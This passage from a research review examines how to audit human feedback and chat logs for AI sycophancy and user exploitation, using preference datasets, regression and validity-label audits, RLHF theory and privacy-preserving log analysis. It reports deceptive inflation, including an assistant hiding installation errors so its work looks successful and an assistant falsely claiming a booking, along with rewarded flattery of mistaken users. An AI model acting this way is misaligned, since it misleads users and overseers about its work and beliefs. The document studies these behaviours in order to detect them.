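The researchers tested what happens without such overlap using HH-RLHF, where the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons contain very different prompts. They used a version with synthetic labels for how each pair would be judged under the other goal, and trained three kinds of reward model, all of which were given each rater's goal. When the goal completely determined the type of prompt in the training data, all three scored below 55% at predicting judgments for the opposite pairing of goal and prompt type, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed goals and prompts more evenly.

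Features of the answers can also be hard to separate. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data, then tested the reward models on answers where the two diverged. Accuracy was 64.5% with no correlation in the training data and 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. Enough data could in principle solve this problem, since some answers had one quality without the other. But if friendly answers in a product are nearly always helpful too, an auditor will have few cases that show how friendliness alone affects ratings.

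### Raters who see only part of the work

Sometimes the user can't see the relevant fact. An assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work in the background, and the user judges the result. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. In one of its examples, an assistant installs graphics software and can add a command that suppresses error messages. A user who isn't suspicious enough prefers the resulting error-free log to one that accurately reports a failure.

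Researchers have modeled a user who forms beliefs about what happened from what is visible and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under those beliefs. Training on these choices therefore rewards work for looking good. The researchers compare an assistant that looks best to the user, but isn't, with a truly best assistant that doesn't look best. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the user, the better-looking assistant must lead the user to overestimate its work more, sacrifice real performance to keep the user from underestimating it, or both. They call the first behavior deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. An auditor who looks only for hidden faults would miss overjustification, such as an assistant filling the screen with unwanted detail to prove that it installed a package.

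One might hope to correct the ratings by working out what users believed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who sees a log without errors thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked and a 10% chance that it failed silently. The user's choices then depend only on the average

0.9 × (value of success) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure)

If this average is 8, the user may value success at 10 and a hidden failure at −10, but the same choices also fit values of 7 and 17, respectively. A training method that inferred the second set of values would reward the assistant for hidden failures.

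Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and exact knowledge of the user's beliefs. But in their example about unwanted detail, the choices contained enough information to recover the user's values. They also tested a correction in four small simulated cases. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. Real users' beliefs are much harder to specify than those of simulated users, so the result is encouraging mainly as a proof of concept.

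### Choices that people regret making

People can also know all the facts and still do something they would rather not do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

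Their model describes a person going through a feed of posts or videos. The person's reflective side wants to continue after each item with probability q. The impulsive side carries on regardless with probability p, which the researchers call the moreishness of the content. Each item is worth v to the reflective side while its interest lasts, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. If the person uses the platform at all, the expected results are

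items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1, q = 1/2 and p = 0, the person consumes two items on average and gains a net benefit of 2. If the platform holds the person's considered interest for longer, raising q to 2/3, consumption rises to three items and the benefit to 3. If the platform instead makes its content harder to put down, raising p to 1/2, consumption also rises to three items but the benefit falls to 1. A company that counts only items consumed would see the same increase in both cases, even in an A/B test.

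Raising p further to 2/3 increases consumption to four items and reduces the benefit to zero. Beyond that point the person in the model stops using the platform altogether, so engagement rises until it suddenly drops to zero. In the model, engagement is a reasonable guide to benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Engagement can mislead even without impulsive behaviour if people need longer to get what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough.

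The model is about feeds, and many people come to an AI assistant with a task to finish, so among AI products it probably fits companion chatbots best. Meta records whether a user writes again within ten minutes. A user who does may be interested, unable to stop, or still in need of a proper answer to the original question.

### The case for deferring to users' choices

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's wishes as the person's actual preferences. A defender of revealed preference, the view that people's choices are the best evidence of what they want, could object that the researchers are deciding this for users, who know their own lives better than any auditor does. If auditors may discount choices they consider unwise, they can call almost any popular feature exploitation.

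Recent experiments give this objection some support. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants did not find a more sycophantic version of a model more useful or more enjoyable than the ordinary version, as we would expect if companies had already matched the level of agreement users like. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant and then chose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice, which suggests they did not mistake agreement for good advice.

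But deference also assumes that choices reveal preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what people want and how they decide. They prove that any set of wants fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any decision process. A user who always rewards praise may love praise and choose well, or hate it and reliably choose the wrong button. The second explanation is absurd, but the clicks cannot rule it out, and the researchers argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot either. Observers exclude it because they already share assumptions about how people think. Defenders of deference rely on one such assumption, so they need to argue for it, just as critics must argue for theirs.

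People's choices may also be weak evidence of what they prefer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response the person had rejected. People failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised specific details of the rejected response. These were paid participants judging unfamiliar text, and users with something at stake might notice more. Still, if people construct many of their preferences on the spot, a single click deserves less deference than the objection assumes. The finding is also a problem for critics, because an informed user's considered verdict may likewise depend on how someone asks for it.

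Asking people what they want does not easily show whether their feedback reflects exploitation or preference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that people often name truthfulness when asked what they want from AI, but may prefer something else when they use it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred unconditional validation, even though it could worsen their judgment.

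*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a study of article recommendations based either on people's actual preferences or on the preferences they wished they had. People read less with the second kind but were more satisfied with how they had spent their time. The paper also warns that steering people away from what they want now, to serve interests that a model predicts, could itself become a subtle form of manipulation.

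Discounting a user's approval risks paternalism most in matters of taste, and much less when the approval depends on a factual mistake. If a user gives a thumbs-up because the assistant falsely said it had made a booking, the user wanted the booking, so an auditor can discount the thumbs-up without overruling the user's values. Defining genuine preference as what users would approve of once informed therefore avoids much of the paternalism, though not all of it.

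A user may know that an assistant flatters everyone, understand the likely effects, and want the flattery anyway. On this definition, the user's approval is genuine and the assistant has not exploited them, even if its answers are sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues similarly view handing decisions to an assistant as harmful only when it distorts people's beliefs or leads them to act against their own values.

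It is harder to say how much the user has to know. The people who chose the sycophantic assistant knew how it talked, but probably didn't know that it could make conversations with other people feel like more effort over time, as the same researchers found. An assistant can also change what its users want. Someone who once asked for criticism may sincerely prefer praise after months of receiving it. An auditor then has to decide which preference counts, and data cannot settle that question.

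### Information from outside the ratings

When the question is factual, three kinds of extra information can help separate exploitation from preference. A validity label records whether the user's claim was correct, so an auditor can check whether agreeable answers win approval even when they endorse mistakes. A delayed outcome, such as a reverted code change or a later expression of regret, can show whether the user still approved of the answer after seeing its consequences. Outside variation in what users see, such as when a model update gives similar people different answers to similar questions, helps separate the effect of the answer from differences between topics and users.

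## Audits of stored preference comparisons

A stored preference pair includes the rejected response, so an auditor with thousands of pairs can look for features that are common in chosen responses and rare in rejected ones. The main sign of exploitation to check for is whether people choose responses that agree with users who are wrong.

The auditor usually samples pairs of responses, labels each one for features such as length, warmth or agreement with the user, and estimates how much each feature raises a response's chance of being chosen. Language models now do most of the labelling, because people would take too long to read tens of thousands of pairs.

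### Estimating what raters reward

An early example comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. Each label f is 1 if response A shows more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they do not differ. A logistic regression then finds the weights a that best predict the raters' choices:

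P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₂₃f₂₃))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of named features in place of the difference between two scores. A weight of 0.24, for example, means that people choose a response with the feature over an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. The researchers used Bayesian regression. They first assumed that each weight was probably close to zero, then updated that assumption with the data to get a range of plausible values for each weight.

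The 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back for testing, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

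These estimates control for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could label it. They also combine users who were right with users who were wrong, but a rater who likes a response because it confirms a correct belief has not been exploited.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model that helped train Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 known misconceptions. For each one, they compared the model's scores for a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception and for truthful responses. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the truthful response also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. But the researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 candidates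 using a preference model, so the test is closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

Many conversations contain no checkable claim. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied requests for personal advice, where a model can flatter by protecting the user's self-image. In 1,404 such requests from three preference datasets, the preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem or to suggest coping instead of acting. Raters seem to have rewarded a gentle tone more than soft advice, and they may well genuinely prefer that tone.

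The later version of this work, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers four datasets. It again found more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses, though the differences were small, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026).

### Finding features automatically

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives features from the data instead of choosing them in advance, so it can find ones an auditor would not have thought of. The researchers turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference and describes each pair with about four of them. A language model reads example pairs and puts each difference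 into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if another model can use it to label new pairs more accurately than chance. A regression then estimates how each feature affects which response is chosen, controlling for length.

The first part of this procedure shows which preferences a dataset could measure, without using the raters' choices. This depends on how the dataset's makers produced the responses. If both responses in nearly every pair agree with the user, the choices can reveal almost nothing about whether raters prefer agreement.

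Movva and colleagues found that raters across seven datasets often had opposite preferences. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disfavoured them. In Community Alignment, responses that were optimistic and left out criticism won 12 percentage points more often. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often, so a model trained on these choices might learn to sound confident even when its answers are uncertain.

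The method cannot show whether such confidence was justified. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The features are also only correlated with the choices. Responses in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these responses lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked.

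### Adding validity labels

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta wanted to know whether raters also favour agreement when the user is wrong. They built an automated grader that first classifies each claim a user makes as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported ("Turmeric cures arthritis"), contested ("Remote work is more productive"), based on religion or values, or unverifiable ("My boss yelled at me today"). It then rates how agreeably the response treats the claim, on a seven-step scale from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It also flags inappropriate agreement, which occurs when a response fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

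To validate the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses, discussed their disagreements, and settled their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 responses, or 92%. In each of the other 24, it flagged a response that the majority had accepted, so it is somewhat too strict. It also matched an expert panel on 92 of 99 examples that the researchers had kept out of its instructions.

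The grader looks less reliable on the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models grade the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Arena, and any two graders agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which response was more validating, or that neither was. If the grading errors are unrelated to the raters' choices, they make any preference for agreement look smaller than it is.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. That left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Each Community Alignment instance is a choice among four responses, so the researchers split those instances into 32,891 pairs. The agreeability gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the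 share in which it was less agreeable.

| Agreeability gap, in percentage points | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The average gaps are modest but stayed positive with all three graders. Ties explain some of the differences between datasets. The two responses were equally agreeable in 39.6% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 51.8% in Arena and 69.8% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Community Alignment used one model to write four responses with diverse values, which may have given annotators little variation in agreement to react to.

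### Why the invalid claims matter most

A large average preference for agreeable responses can be harmless. If most users in a dataset are right, raters who want correct answers will often choose the response that agrees with the user. The preference for agreeable responses when the user's claim is invalid is a better test of exploitation, because a rater who wanted the truth would tend to choose the response that challenged the user.

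The averages rank the datasets in the wrong order for an auditor trying to find where the data reward a model for endorsing something wrong. HH-RLHF has a higher overall gap than Arena, but its gap on invalid moral claims is only 3.4 points, compared with 23.4 in Arena. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the response that challenged the claim. An auditor who saw only the averages would worry most about HH-RLHF and might miss that the reward is strongest for invalid moral claims in Arena.

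These figures are less certain than they look because the researchers say only that each slice contains more than 100 comparisons. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, chance could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction. Arena's +23.4 would still be distinguishable from zero, but Community Alignment's −2.3 would not. Nor does the −2.3 show that Community Alignment is free of the problem, since the gap for invalid factual claims among its annotators in the United States was +10.1 points, based on 375 comparisons.

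Arena's large gap may also have causes other than a taste for agreement. Movva and colleagues found that refusals win 31 points less often on Arena, though they are often correct responses to toxic requests. Some responses that challenge an invalid moral claim probably also refuse to help with the user's plan. The two responses also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared raw shares of choices, whereas Sharma and colleagues used a regression to adjust for other features of the responses. An auditor could combine the two methods by running the regression separately on valid and invalid claims.

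The stricter measure, the flag for inappropriate agreement, gives smaller gaps of 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The grader also flags the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim. In Arena pairs where only one response had this opposite fault, voters rejected that response about 74% of the time. They chose the inappropriately agreeing response about 55% of the time in pairs that had only one. Much of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected.

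A grader that shares a user's misconception will label the user's claim valid and count agreement with it as deserved, so an audit that relies on validity labels is weakest on the errors that are hardest to notice. The labels are also little help with matters of taste or facts that only the user knows, because the grader can't check such claims.

### Whether a bias in the data reaches the model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the comparisons they audited, so the gaps they found describe raters' choices but not what a model would learn from them. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals by training a reward model on Arena votes. On a benchmark of safety questions, the model picked the right response only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%,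 with no loss of general performance. Because only the votes had changed, this is good evidence that the reward model had learned raters' dislike of refusals. An auditor could run the same test on votes that favour agreement with invalid claims.

The next step, from reward model to chatbot, is the subject of a mathematical analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider a user who states a false belief and a model that either agrees or corrects it. For light training, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately

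change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the covariance is taken over the responses that the model would have given beforehand. It is positive if responses that agree tend to earn higher rewards than responses that correct. If the model initially agrees with probability p, then

Cov(agreement, reward) = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

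The difference in rewards determines the direction of the change, and p(1 − p) limits its size. Suppose that every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 1. This is no longer light training and requires the exact solution, which multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Preference training can therefore do the most damage when the model already gives both kinds of response fairly often.

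Shapira and colleagues also work out which biases in the comparisons produce a reward for agreement. What matters is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, and this can differ in sign from a simple count of wins. Suppose that in nine out of ten such comparisons raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time, and in the tenth they choose the correction 99% of the time. The agreeing response wins 54% of choices overall, but the average log-odds are

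0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

so a reward model that fits these choices exactly will on average favour correction. A positive agreeability gap is thus a warning sign, but it does not prove that the reward favours agreement.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief, researchers added such beliefs to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

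On most prompts, these reward models favoured correction. Whether training makes a model more sycophantic overall depends on how strong the two effects are and how often each kind of prompt occurs. In this study, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. But the researchers had planted the mistaken beliefs and ordered the responses, so the 30% to 40% figure is not an estimate for questions people actually ask.

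### How much was there before preference training

Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is already present by the end of that stage. They tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks to measure whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or protects the user's self-image.

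In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the fine-tuned version's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained version's. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The effect seems to depend on the training recipe, since OLMo 3's score rose on all three benchmarks and SmolLM3's rose on none.

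The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, whose score for echoing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final training stage that used automatically checkable rewards rather than human preferences.

Tülu 3 scored 84.8% on the opinion benchmark before preference training and 92.0% after, so the earlier score was 92% of the later one. That ratio slightly understates the importance of preference training, because the benchmark offers two options and a model that ignored the user might still match the user's view about half the time. Measured from a 50% baseline, the fine-tuned version had 83% of the later version's excess agreement, so most of the excess was still present before preference training.

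Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in the models' internal activity associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all used for fine-tuning. This suggests, but does not show, that those datasets caused the behaviour. If the example answers came from older chatbots that had themselves learned from human ratings, raters' tastes could also have entered indirectly during fine-tuning.

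It is still unclear how much sycophancy comes from the earliest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In tests by Yang and colleagues, base models abandoned correct answers under pressure in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than the fine-tuned versions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families and found that this behaviour was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. Base models are not built for conversation, so the results may depend heavily on how researchers prompt them and which incoherent answers they discard.

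The studies by Shapira and by Yang conflict less than their titles suggest. If rewards favour agreement on a minority of prompts and correction on the rest, preference training should raise sycophancy in some models and lower it in others. The theory also predicts that training amplifies tendencies a model already has, and Yang and colleagues found many such tendencies after fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude 2 fits both accounts. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic beforehand.

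Deliberately biased rewards can also have modest effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scores from an automated judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to reward agreement. When the judge emphasised these values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the judge favoured their opposites. The gap was still growing when training stopped after 1,000 steps.

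The study by Yang and colleagues is strong evidence that preference data did not cause most of the sycophancy in the three models it covers, but it is much weaker evidence about products such as ChatGPT. Those models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas a company can train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, release the result, and train again on reactions to the new version. A small average increase in sycophancy also would not have ruled out the April 2025 failure of GPT-4o, in which OpenAI had added a new reward to an existing mix.

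### Raters who are tired or distressed

The audits so far treat a rater's preferences as stable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes checking whether those preferences change with working conditions. For example, annotators who spend weeks on distressing material might begin to favour responses that offer immediate emotional comfort.

More data would not remove such a bias if it affected many raters in the same direction. Suppose rested raters choose the comforting response 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 60% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the dataset will show a preference of about 55% however large it grows. Agreement between raters, a common quality check, might also miss the bias, because raters under the same strain may agree with one another.

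So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and the researchers report no evidence that the bias exists. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. A direct test would require data on what each rater had seen earlier, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. Public datasets usually lack this information, but the companies that manage annotators may have some of it.

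### Public datasets as stand-ins for production data

The three datasets in the Meta study differ by as much as 26 percentage points on invalid moral claims. An auditor could not have predicted the result for one from the other two, so there is little reason to think that any of them predicts the result for a company's private feedback. Meta trains chatbots on users' reactions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited only public datasets. Some of the researchers also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that had the best result, although the team has published its code.

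Arena is probably the closest substitute, but its voters know they are judging a contest, and they do not always vote for the more accurate response. Selection bias is also a much larger problem in a product, where users can skip giving feedback, than among paid annotators, who must state a preference.

People who rate a product's answers usually wrote the questions too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes feedback more sycophantic, because raters who share a user's misconception will tend to reward a response that confirms it, and when the rater is the user, they always share it. If so, thumbs data should be more sycophantic than comparisons labelled by independent raters. But authorship cannot be the whole explanation, since the annotators of Community Alignment also started their own conversations and showed the smallest average gap.

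Public pairs also omit the user information available to a deployed assistant. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user made a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Products with memory routinely give models such information, so an auditor of production feedback would need to see the profile that accompanied each rated answer as well as the conversation.

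A company could run this audit on its own records. Where it has side-by-side choices, it can apply the same grader and report the gap for invalid claims separately. Thumbs data lack a rejected response, so there it can compare the ratings of agreeable and challenging answers to similar invalid claims, though differences between the users may distort the result. It could also have its reward model score an agreeing and a correcting response to each of those prompts, which would show directly whether the next model will be rewarded for agreeing with users who are wrong.

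## Mining conversation logs while protecting privacy

Most conversations with an assistant never produce a preference pair or a click. To find out how often a model flatters people or people catch its mistakes, an auditor has to examine the conversations. These can contain medical histories, family quarrels and trade secrets, and there are too many for people to read. Several companies now have language models label the conversations and show analysts only the totals.

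### Clio and similar systems

Anthropic built Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study conversations with Claude. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), a model first answers a fixed set of questions, called facets, about each conversation. Facets might include what task the user is working on, or whether the assistant ever pushes back. The model is instructed to leave private details out of its answers. Clio counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It turns each free-text answer into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each item to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items.

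Another model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a final model check removes clusters whose descriptions still reveal something private. Analysts see only the remaining clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can identify topics, but an auditor looking for exploitation needs to know how the assistant behaved. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover facets for judging a model's behaviour.

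Such facets can easily mislead. If a question asks for a fault in every conversation, the model will name one even where the assistant did nothing wrong. The prompt for writing descriptions also encourages the model to name harms clearly, so it can label ordinary agreement "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common a behaviour is, and clusters for seeing what it looks like.

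Clio protects privacy through several imperfect layers, not a mathematical guarantee. A team at Imperial College London could not identify any user from clusters that Anthropic planned to publish. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that such layered protections can leak private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system from Google that does offer a guarantee, using differential privacy to limit how much any one record can change the published result. Google has since applied it to real image prompts in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026).

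### What the totals leave out

The biggest loss is the link between one user's conversations. Suppose someone asks about an investment in March, gets an enthusiastic answer, and returns in June to say the money is gone. The second conversation contains a delayed outcome of the first, but in Clio's output they are at most two unlinked entries in two clusters. Each study also draws its own random sample, so combining studies does not restore the link. Anthropic could keep the link. When it uses Clio to investigate abuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

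Receiving only totals also limits which questions an auditor can answer afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. One group, at Stanford, analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). It received clusters, their sizes, and tables that cross one facet with another. Tables like these could show that users rate agreement highly and that users are often wrong, but not whether users rate agreement highly when they are wrong, because that requires crossing three facets. An auditor could avoid this problem by combining two facets into one question, such as whether the assistant endorsed a false claim, but would have to choose that question before the analysis is run.

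Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that labelling errors are hard to catch because nobody can look up the conversations behind a surprising figure. Outside research groups first tested their questions on public conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude.

Shao and colleagues checked each facet on ten public conversations. The model's labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they refined the questions until all the labels matched. This final result is weak evidence of accuracy because they tested the refined questions on the same conversations they had used to refine them. Even ten correct labels on ten new conversations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

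### Public and donated logs

The outside groups used WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting its researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Anyone can read WildChat, relabel it and check someone else's labels, which is impossible with Clio's output.

WildChat users who know that strangers will read their conversations may well avoid the subjects on which flattery does the most harm. The dataset also skews towards casual and creative use, and its models are old. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing the models.

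Users can also donate their own chat histories. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Some came through a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

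Donated logs preserve the link between a person's conversations, which Clio removes, so the researchers could follow one person over months. For some participants, journalists had confirmed the events described in the logs. But selection was extreme, with every participant included because something had gone wrong. The logs can therefore show what such cases look like but not how common they are.

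### Classifiers that look for sycophancy

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude was sycophantic toward ordinary users. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the assistant was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

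The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic thinks that empathy training and hearing only one side make it harder for Claude to stay neutral. Some of the difference may come from the grading. An assistant cannot fail the test of keeping its position if nobody challenges it. A grader could also easily think the assistant is giving in when it justifiably changes its advice because the user has added a relevant fact.

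Moore and colleagues used a Gemini model to check messages in the donated logs for 28 features, six of which counted as sycophancy. At least one of the six appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages according to one passage of the paper, and in more than 80% according to another.

The category is broad enough to include summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. The chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, they attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%.

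Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the conversation lasted more than twice as long as after other messages. A company that counts messages as engagement would record this as a success. The romance may not have caused the extra length, since a user who is already attached to a chatbot is likely to write more anyway.

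Most of these studies treat the conversation as if the assistant knew nothing else about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that missing context in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 38 American students to use a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual assistant for two weeks, and the students sent an average of 90 queries each.

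The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full history, with a short memory profile made from that history, or with unrelated artificial conversations of the same length. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

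| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile raised the rate far more than the full history it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the facts about the user. Unrelated conversations also raised Llama's rate by 15 points and Gemini's by 9, so some of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user.

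The researchers assigned the contexts, so the study supports a causal conclusion about these models on these ten problems. It also suggests that logs of short, isolated conversations will understate sycophancy in products with memory. WildChat conversations, for example, average 2.5 turns.

All these rates depend on how well a model recognises sycophancy. The judge that Jain and colleagues used matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. In Moore and colleagues' study, the model's labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of 560 sampled messages.

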